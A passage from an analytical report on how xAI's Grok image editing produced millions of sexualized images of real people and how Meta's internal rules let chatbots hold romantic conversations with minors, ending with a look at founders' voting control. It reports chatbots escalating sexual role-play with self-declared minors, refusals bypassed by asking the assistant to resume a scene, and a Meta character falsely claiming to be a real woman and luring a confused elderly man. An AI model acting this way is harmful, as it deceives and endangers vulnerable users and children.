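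Early accounts disagreed about how explicit "Spicy" was. Schwartz wrote that filters prevented actual nudity. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter that fifteen organizations sent to federal and state authorities on 14 August, cites an xAI employee's post that the mode "can do nudity". It also describes how a reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first attempt, without asking for nudity. The organizations complained about the age check too, which on phones was a box asking for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in.

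When the organizations tested the tool on 11 August, it did not offer "Spicy" for uploaded photographs of real people. They called this limit "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment" and warned that removing it would lead to a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes. This supports both sides of the later argument about motive. xAI had evidently recognized that real photographs needed separate treatment, but by mid-August it had also received a public warning about what would happen if it removed the limit.

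Allowing some sexual content also makes it harder to block the rest. A company that refuses all of it needs a filter that recognizes nudity, but if it allows some, it must also judge whether the person shown is real, an adult and willing. It often can't tell from the picture alone. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company without a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

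### Image editing for everyone on X

In December 2025 xAI added its image-editing tools to X, free for anyone with an account. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to 29 December. Users could now ask Grok to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok's account would publish the result.

Grok had been able to do some of this for months. Siddiqui and colleagues report that users had complained publicly, and that one post about it in June drew more than 27 million views. A worker on the image generator told them that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The December release made the feature easier to use and available to far more people.

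On 31 December Musk shared two Grok-made pictures, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase. The feature was only two days old, so usage would probably have risen without Musk's posts, but few people could have advertised it to a larger audience.

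In many of the requests, users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the pictures showed children. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found public figures in only 6% of 20,000 images and concluded that the other people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women.

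### Why a public reply differs from a private picture

Tools for making fake nudes existed long before Grok. To use a private one, a person has to find it, upload a photograph and then share the result before anyone else sees it. On X, a user only had to type a sentence under a woman's post. Grok then published the picture in that thread, where she and her followers would see it, so it was public before she could complain.

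In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the author of the post they were answering, which suggests that users often call Grok into other people's threads. The figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so it does not measure abuse. But a user who asks for an image edit may want to change the other person's photograph.

The publicity also helped the practice spread, because every published picture showed other users that the request worked. A guest on PBS said that this had turned sexual abuse into a meme, and compared it to connecting the anonymous forum 4chan to a network that politicians and brands use. At the peak, people were using Grok this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Conger and colleagues cite research showing that Mr.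 Deepfakes, one of the largest forums devoted to fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's output was on a far larger scale, though the totals aren't directly comparable because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

A picture made in private can still do serious damage, because its maker can send it to the victim's school or employer, and the victim may never learn which tool produced it. But xAI faced a far higher risk of exposure in X's public threads and released the tool there anyway, so a low chance of getting caught is a poor explanation for its decision.

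### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published the estimate on 22 January 2026.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes how CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X and sorted them with the help of AI. A spokesperson told South West Londoner that people had also reviewed the sample. CCDH's results, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, show that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, and that 101 of them appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents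 about 231 images, so CCDH estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Sampling error would shift the larger total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes in classifying the images, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

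The "sexualized" category was broad, covering sexual poses, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, and fluid intended to look sexual. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily pointed out that CCDH did not separate edited photographs of real people from images that Grok had made from scratch, or say how many people had consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves. It is therefore unknown how many of the three million images were nonconsensual, although the complaints and the wording of the requests suggest the number was very large.

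Press accounts give different periods for CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images. CCDH's period ran from 29 December to 8 January, or 11 days counting both dates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the end date. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that two state lawsuits put the period at eight days. CCDH's published rate of 190 images a minute fits 11 days, whereas three million images in eight days would be about 260 a minute. Some articles give nine days, which is the period of a separate estimate by The New York Times.

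Three groups measured the surge, each with its own definition.

| Who measured | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |

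The Times's share is the lowest partly because it leaves out men and children. Applying that share to all 4.4 million images gives at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, which the reporters call a conservative figure. The three groups used different software and definitions, and each found sexualized or scantily dressed people in two-fifths to two-thirds of the images Grok was publishing.

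### What xAI restricted, and when

xAI said very little for the first few days. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a 3 January post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that were being urgently fixed. A day earlier, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) had explained that a widely shared "apology" was text Grok had generated at a user's request. xAI itself had not issued one. Posts by Grok about its own repairs are poor evidence of what xAI was doing, unless staff wrote them.

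X introduced its first restriction on 8 January (9 January according to Futurism, possibly because of time zones), allowing only users who paid for certain premium features to request images from Grok's account. The number of images dropped significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. But paying users could still make the same pictures, and Grok's website still produced explicit ones for free, according to Futurism's timeline. A paywall offers some protection because it reduces the number of users and payment details make them easier to trace. It also meant that people had to pay xAI's social network to keep using the feature that had caused the outcry.

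X announced the second restriction on 14 January. It said it had added "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to block the creation of such images where they were illegal, and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

The measures worked on X but much less well elsewhere, according to outside checks. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Since the drop came before or just as X announced the second restriction, xAI had probably already tightened its filters without announcing it. A paywall would reduce the number of images but would not obviously change what the remaining users asked for. By 22 January, Grok on X was ignoring most requests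 to put women in bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still complied with requests for somewhat less revealing clothing.

AI Forensics could still get far more explicit results on the Grok website and app than on X, including full nudity. On 19 January it was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the app after the announcement. Removal was also slow. Gilmour (2026) reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 images in CCDH's sample that appeared to show children were still public on X on 15 January.

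xAI may have started with public replies because they did the most immediate harm, which would be a sensible order of work. But that was also where journalists were counting, and a company concerned mainly with bad publicity would have started there too.

xAI later advertised for more safety staff, but it kept adult content as part of the product. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the standard that Musk announced in March 2026: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." A film rating measures how explicit a scene is. It does not deal with consent, because actors agree to appear in a film and the women in the January pictures had agreed to nothing. In January Musk had at least specified that the nudity Grok allowed was of "imaginary adult humans".

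### "Not a failure but a feature"

Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary on 23 November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the central allegation in Virginia's complaint: "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. It also alleges that Musk led the decision to set Grok apart through sexual content, according to The Record. Oregon Attorney General Rayfield makes much the same claim in a press release from the state's justice department, calling the missing safety measures "a feature, not a bug" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

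Thirty-five attorneys general had used the phrase ten months earlier, in a January letter to xAI that the law firm Kelley Drye describes in *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The attorneys general accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems and that outside "bad actors" were involved, but said Grok deserved special attention. In March, the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) accused the same group of companies of breaking the city's consumer protection law. Baltimore bases its allegations partly on "information and belief", the usual legal wording for claims a plaintiff thinks are true but has not yet proved.

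The company responds that criminals abused a legitimate tool. In a statement to the Associated Press, it said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. Musk had said in January that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes had unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately.

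xAI clearly chose to sell sexual content. SpaceX's own share filing lists "Spicy" and "Unhinged" among modes designed to produce less reserved answers. It is disputed whether the company also chose to let people make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Some of the evidence supports the states. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the people Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed. Virginia also alleges that xAI, in its published system prompt, told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The marketing evidence is weaker. Virginia cites xAI's early promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions", but that promise shows little about what the company intended for photographs two years later.

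The August limit on uploaded photographs is evidence in xAI's favor, since a company that wanted nonconsensual images would have had no reason to impose it. xAI could also have sold adult content about fictional people without wanting what happened in January.

Its account of bad actors fits people who worked hard to get around filters, but not the users who openly requested the bulk of the January images, often in a few plain words. Those images made up around half of Grok's public output. The word "promptly" is also hard to accept. In July 2025 xAI switched Grok off on X the same day it noticed the antisemitic posts. In January it didn't restrict image requests until the eighth or announce a block on the edits themselves until the fourteenth. That month Musk was posting about Grok's rise in the app rankings and the extra computers needed to meet demand.

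The most likely explanation, less dramatic than Virginia's, is that xAI wanted growth, thought permissiveness would bring it, and did not spend the time and money needed to protect people who had never agreed to appear in the pictures. G includes those savings along with the new users, so xAI could gain from weak safeguards without wanting anyone to be abused.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images. Neither report shows how much of the increase came from the scandal, or that xAI expected any of it before the release. The Virginia and Oregon complaints don't settle the question of intent either, because, as Rankin notes, both rely heavily on what journalists had already reported.

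## How Meta's chatbot rules came to permit romantic talk with minors

xAI advertised Grok's sexual features. Meta's permission for romantic chatbots was in an internal document, the Content Risk Standards, and the public learned of it only when Reuters published parts of the text on 14 August 2025. One passage made it acceptable for Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passage an error and deleted it. If that is right, the case says little about reputation, because a company can't weigh a risk it doesn't know it is taking.

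### What the rulebook was for

People who rate a chatbot's answers shape much of its manner. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, workers called annotators judge them, and the company adjusts the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. Smith (2025) describes contract workers, hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, who help improve Meta's chatbots by reading people's conversations with them. The company gives annotators a rulebook so that those working for different contractors agree on what a bad answer looks like.

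Meta's rulebook ran to more than 200 pages. According to Bellan (2025), in *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, it consisted largely of sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers and the reasons for each verdict. Both engineers and annotators used it.

Permissions in such a document affect training mostly through the answers that annotators don't mark down. If the rulebook lists flirting with a user who says she is 14 as acceptable, annotators have no reason to penalize it, and the model keeps flirting. The standards included a caution that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but that would not discourage flirting much if users spend longer with a chatbot that flirts. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best guides to how such systems will behave, and wished AI companies would be more open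 about these decisions.

### What the rules allowed and forbade

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* relays Reuters' finding that Meta's rules let a chatbot tell children they were attractive. In one sample answer, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did not let it describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reports a sample role-play with a minor in which the chatbot led the user to a bed and spoke of embraces and kisses. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, notes that the rules forbade a chatbot to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play.

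Meta officially bars younger children from its platforms. US Senator Markey (2025) pointed out in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that the rulebook nevertheless contained repeated examples of chatbots talking to them.

The document also let a chatbot tell someone that advanced colon cancer is usually treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. An exception to the ban on hate speech also let it write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

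| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are children | Romantic or sensual conversation; praise for a child's looks | Describing sexual actions in role-play; presenting a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Health, law and money | False information | Definitive advice, with wording such as "I recommend" |
| Race | Demeaning arguments, at a user's request | Other hate speech |
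| Famous people | A false story about a royal's sexual health, with a disclaimer | Nude or topless pictures of Taylor Swift |
| Violent pictures | Punches and kicks, even against the elderly | Death and gore |

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She said a platform that lets a user post something troubling is in a different position from a company whose own software produces it.

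The entry on Taylor Swift shows that someone at Meta had thought closely about awkward requests. If a user asked for a picture of her topless with her hands over her breasts, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Meta's rules on sexual images of celebrities were far stricter than xAI's practice with Grok Imagine.

### Meta's explanation

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". He said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also said that its policies prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors, as well as content that sexualizes children, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them in early August. It declined to share the new version and left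 unchanged other passages that Reuters had questioned.

According to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. A reviewer who signs off on 200 pages can plausibly miss a bad line, and large companies often have rules that contradict each other. But it is hard to believe that several departments overlooked a general permission, several worked examples and a cut-off at age 13, which somebody had to choose.

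Two weeks later, however, another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged that the chatbots had been able to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance in ways that Meta had considered appropriate, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025). She may have meant milder conversations than the ones Reuters quoted. Still, if Meta considered some romantic talk with teenagers appropriate, it had decided to allow it, and "erroneous" probably means that it came to regret that decision.

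Nobody outside Meta knows who wrote the passages or whether the people who approved the document had read them. In a letter dated 8 September 2025, Markey asked how the company adds examples to the standards and approves them, and a full answer would settle most of the question.

### How Meta loosened its limits

Meta at first kept strict limits on racy conversation, even as startups filled the app stores with sexual companions, according to The Wall Street Journal's investigation *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025). Those limits suited a business that serves all ages and depends on advertising. At this stage, concern for its reputation seems to have restrained Meta.

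In 2023, at the hacker conference Defcon, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely to misbehave than its rivals, and it was also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe. According to people familiar with the episode, Meta then loosened its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It did so despite staff warnings that this would give adults access to sexualized characters who were minors, and give minors access to chatbots that would role-play sex with them.

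Internal messages from early 2024 cover the next few months. New Mexico's attorney general obtained them in a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public on 26 January 2026. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries the Reuters report on them.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic characters under 18 for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that it sexualized minors. In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its approach as a matter of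 choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations. In March two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. One wrote that staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

The headline of Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) somewhat overstates what these messages show. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Stone has a point about explicit chatbots, but the messages fit New Mexico's account better on parental controls and non-explicit romance. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so all of this evidence comes from employees' reports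 of what he wanted.

The messages also make Meta's claim of an error less convincing. By March 2024, Meta's leaders had apparently decided to allow chatbots to engage in romantic talk with minors but not explicit sexual talk, at least with the younger ones. The Content Risk Standards set nearly the same limit, so they look more like a record of that decision than a departure from it.

Zuckerberg was still impatient in the autumn of 2024. He asked managers why the chatbots could not use a person's profile data in conversation, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. By then safety staff had given up on a complete ban on romance. They instead asked Meta to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play.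 Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from chatbots that other users had made. Meta denies that he resisted adding safeguards.

Jeff Horwitz also reported for Reuters that Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Horwitz had written the Journal's investigation too, as a footnote in a letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) shows, and the two articles may share sources, so the Reuters report is weaker confirmation than a different reporter's account would be. The court documents are better support because they come from Meta's own files.

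### The Journal's tests

The Journal's reporters began testing the chatbots in January 2025, after hearing about the staff's concerns. Over several months they held hundreds of conversations, varying the scenario and the user's age. They tested Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and a wide range of characters that users had built with Meta's tools.

Both kinds of chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and sometimes escalated it. At the start of the testing, Meta AI did this with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It also did so in the voices of celebrities, whose contracts restricted such use (Fortune, 2025). Some user-made characters presented themselves as children.

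Meta AI often refused or changed the subject to something harmless, such as building a snowman. But the testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use they described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The reporters were looking for failures, so their results don't measure how often real teenagers had such conversations. The spokesman also spoke of people spending hours manipulating the product, but a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even for a user who claimed to be 13.

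Meta made changes anyway, blocking accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and giving teenagers a version that refused to go beyond kissing. These first changes brought the assistant closer to Meta's written rules, which set about the same limit, but left the rules themselves unchanged. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) complained to Zuckerberg on 29 April and state attorneys general followed in May, but the passages on children stayed in the standards until August.

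### Why Meta wanted companions

Meta's product staff had hoped people would use the chatbots to plan holidays, talk about sports and get help with history homework. Despite repeated efforts to steer them, people mainly used the characters for companionship, often with a romantic side. Strict limits on romance would therefore have weakened the most popular part of the product.

Zuckerberg thought the potential market for companion chatbots was huge. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that most people have fewer friends than they would like. He thought chatbots probably wouldn't replace human relationships, but could add to people's social lives once the technology improved and the stigma faded. Meta's models were slightly behind the best in outside rankings, but it had an advantage in companions that few rivals could match, because it already knew a great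 deal about its users' tastes and could put chatbots in their message inboxes.

Meta also had an advertising motive. Alison Lee, formerly of Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that social media companies have long encouraged more use to sell more advertising. She argued that the best way to keep people coming back is to prey on their desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". Companion chatbots could prey on that desire more directly than a news feed.

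It is unclear how much chatbot use Meta was protecting. The attorneys general wrote in May 2025 that nearly a billion people used the assistant each month, while the Journal found that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users. Both may be right, since the assistant is in the search bar of Meta's apps and many people may have used it only in passing. Zuckerberg seems to have cared more about what Meta could gain from chatbots later than about what it was already gaining.

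Meta no longer had "less to gain," as LeCun had put it. G in the inequality had grown because the company's chief executive now saw companions as the next stage of social media and was afraid of missing it.

Nick Clegg, one of Meta's most senior executives and its head of global policy until early 2025, also warned the company about its reputation. He wrote in an email that sexual interaction could become the main way teenagers used the companions, asked whether Meta really wanted the products to be known for that, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". This differs from xAI's account of July 2025, in which nobody foresaw the antisemitic posts. The email also suggests that Clegg thought the public would probably find out, so a belief that Meta would never get caught can't fully explain why it kept going.

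### "Big sis Billie"

Reuters published a second article about Meta's chatbots in August 2025, this one about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke and had recently begun having bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger he talked with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a character Meta had introduced in 2023 with the likeness of the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The chatbot told him repeatedly that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to New York, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

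According to his death certificate, he died of injuries from the fall. The chatbot did not directly cause the fall, but the transcript leaves little doubt about why he was making the trip. Meta declined to comment on his death.

The conversation was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play, and he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic and proposed a meeting. Messenger displayed a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type below the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the profile picture.

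In April, Meta had said that people had to work hard to make its chatbots misbehave. It was defending them over sexual role-play, which is more extreme than anything in this transcript, but Wongbandue did not have to work at all to make Billie misbehave. The Content Risk Standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meeting in person. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters still did both. When Meta deleted the passages on children, it continued to allow romantic role-play with adults.

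### The corrections after August 2025

On 29 August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. It described these as interim changes. In September Business Insider obtained Meta's new guidelines for contractors (Engadget, *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*). They banned romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, as well as advice to minors about intimacy (TechBriefly, 2025). Meta had gone from permitting romance with minors to forbidding it within two months of Reuters' questions.

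Parental controls took longer. Staff had asked for a parental off switch by March 2024. Nineteen months later, on 17 October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what topics their children discussed. They also said that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education and sports, and that Meta had modeled its chatbots' answers to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and up.

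The Associated Press (2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Meta's reason was that the assistant offers helpful information and educational opportunities. But the assistant was one of the chatbots that had role-played sex with test accounts the Journal set up as 13-year-olds, so the new switch did not address a large part of the original problem.

The controls were still unavailable on 23 January 2026, when Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*). The pause applies to users who gave a teenage birthday and to those who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software flags as possibly younger. Meta said it was building a better version of the characters. Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new ones would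 stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies.

Meta made this announcement three days before the New Mexico documents became public and shortly before the trial. It had reason to want the characters out of teenagers' reach by then, though nothing on record shows that the case determined the timing. In September 2023, Markey had asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and more than two years later he got what he wanted on the characters.

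The later additions mostly concern the assistant, Meta AI. In April 2026, Meta began letting parents who supervise a teenager's account see the topics the teenager had raised with the assistant in the past seven days (Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026)). According to a Meta help page, parents see at most ten topics at a time and cannot see the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies. A parent might therefore learn that a child had asked about relationships without learning that the chatbot had flirted. Withholding the conversation is a reasonable way to protect a teenager's privacy, but it makes the tool a poor check on the chatbot.

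In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). That month, its notice about the AI characters still gave no date for their return. On 5 October Meta began extending parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a more restrictive "Limited Content" setting (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico won a court-ordered ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, but Meta's August settlement with 51 other attorneys general does not include one.

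There is little outside evidence on whether Meta's corrections work. The Journal tested the first one, made in April 2025, and found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic fantasies with users who said they were underage. A sexualized character posing as a schoolgirl, which the Journal's reporters had reported to Meta in February, was still available two months later. Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the chatbots that Meta retrained that autumn.

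NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes evidence from Damon McCoy, a professor there and an expert witness for New Mexico, that the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time in the company's own tests. This was the worst result, and companies usually design such tests to provoke failures, so it does not mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations broke the rules. It also doesn't compare the chatbots before and after the corrections. A separate report in September 2025 found that many of Instagram's safety features either did not work well or did not exist (Republic World (2025)). That report did not cover the chatbots, but it is a reason to check Meta's announcements against the product.

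Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters is probably the most dependable of the corrections, because it keeps teenagers from talking to the characters. Meta still has to identify teenagers who have lied about their age, however, and the pause does not cover the assistant.

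## Who inside each company could stop a launch

Meta's safety staff and its policy chief, Nick Clegg, warned against romantic chatbots, but according to employees, Zuckerberg mostly overruled them. The weight a decision-maker gives to a possible loss, w, depends on their position as well as their temperament. A hired chief executive can lose the job over a scandal. Nobody can dismiss a founder who holds most of the votes, so the founder can keep acting on a low w that a board might not tolerate in a hired executive.

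### How ten votes a share separate control from ownership

SpaceX and Meta each have two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, which belong almost entirely to the founder, carry ten. This means the founder can be sure of controlling the company without owning about half of it, as he would need to if every share carried one vote.

If a founder owns 100 Class B shares with ten votes each and the public owns 900 Class A shares with one vote each, the founder has 1,000 votes against 900 and controls the company with a tenth of its value. If a scandal then destroys $100 million of the company's value, the founder loses $10 million and the public loses $90 million, but the public can't vote the founder out. The founder keeps a majority with any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%.

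SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Musk's share of the votes was about 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more, according to figures from the cover of the final prospectus reproduced in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the final prospectus, lists Elon Musk as owning about 6.07 billion of the company's 13.09 billion shares, or 46%. That includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if certain conditions are met, some of them tied to performance. Without those shares, his stake would be about 40%.

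For Meta, the figures come from Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

| | Musk at SpaceX, June 2026 | Zuckerberg at Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | about 82% | 60.8% |
| Share of the company | about 46% | about 13.5% |
| Owner's part of each $100 lost | $46 | $13.50 |

Zuckerberg is fairly similar to the founder in the example. Musk owns a far larger share of his company, which is relevant to the argument that large owners should be careful. The SpaceX figures describe his position after the scandals of July 2025 and January 2026. At the time of those scandals, xAI was still a separate private company, and he already controlled it.

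### What a dissenting SpaceX shareholder can do

SpaceX is a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder has most of the votes. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules, and SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions. For example, it does not expect the committee that sets executives' pay and nominates directors to consist entirely of independent directors. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. Musk holds about 93% of the Class B shares.

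Shareholders who can't win a vote can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf, if they believe the directors ignored a serious danger. SpaceX allows these suits only from a shareholder or group with at least 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A pension fund with $1 billion of SpaceX stock would need shareholders with about $52 billion more to join it.

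Antonio Gracias, who holds about 3.8% of the shares through investment funds, is the only holder in the ownership table besides Musk who meets that threshold alone. He is an unlikely plaintiff because he sits on SpaceX's board and his firm, Valor Equity Partners, leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements worth just over $20 billion.

The same 3% threshold applies to most shareholder proposals. The proposer must also have held the shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so a critic who wanted a vote on Grok's safeguards would have to solicit Musk.

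Other disputes between shareholders and the company go to a Texas business court, without a jury. Shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action, so a small shareholder's case is hardly worth the legal fees. If a judge elsewhere refuses, in a final ruling, to transfer a case to the Texas court, the case goes to private arbitration. Texas law also presumes that directors acted in good faith, and a shareholder must prove something as serious as fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so showing that a launch was reckless might not be enough.

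Courts may strike down some of these terms. SpaceX tells investors that it expects legal challenges, although a federal court has enforced a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company. The terms bind only shareholders, so a woman whose photograph Grok altered or a state attorney general could still sue.

Investors could have objected by not buying SpaceX shares. Before the sale, the activist investor SOC Investment Group warned potential buyers about SpaceX's governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. SpaceX still sold at least $75 billion of shares.

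### What Meta's shareholders asked for

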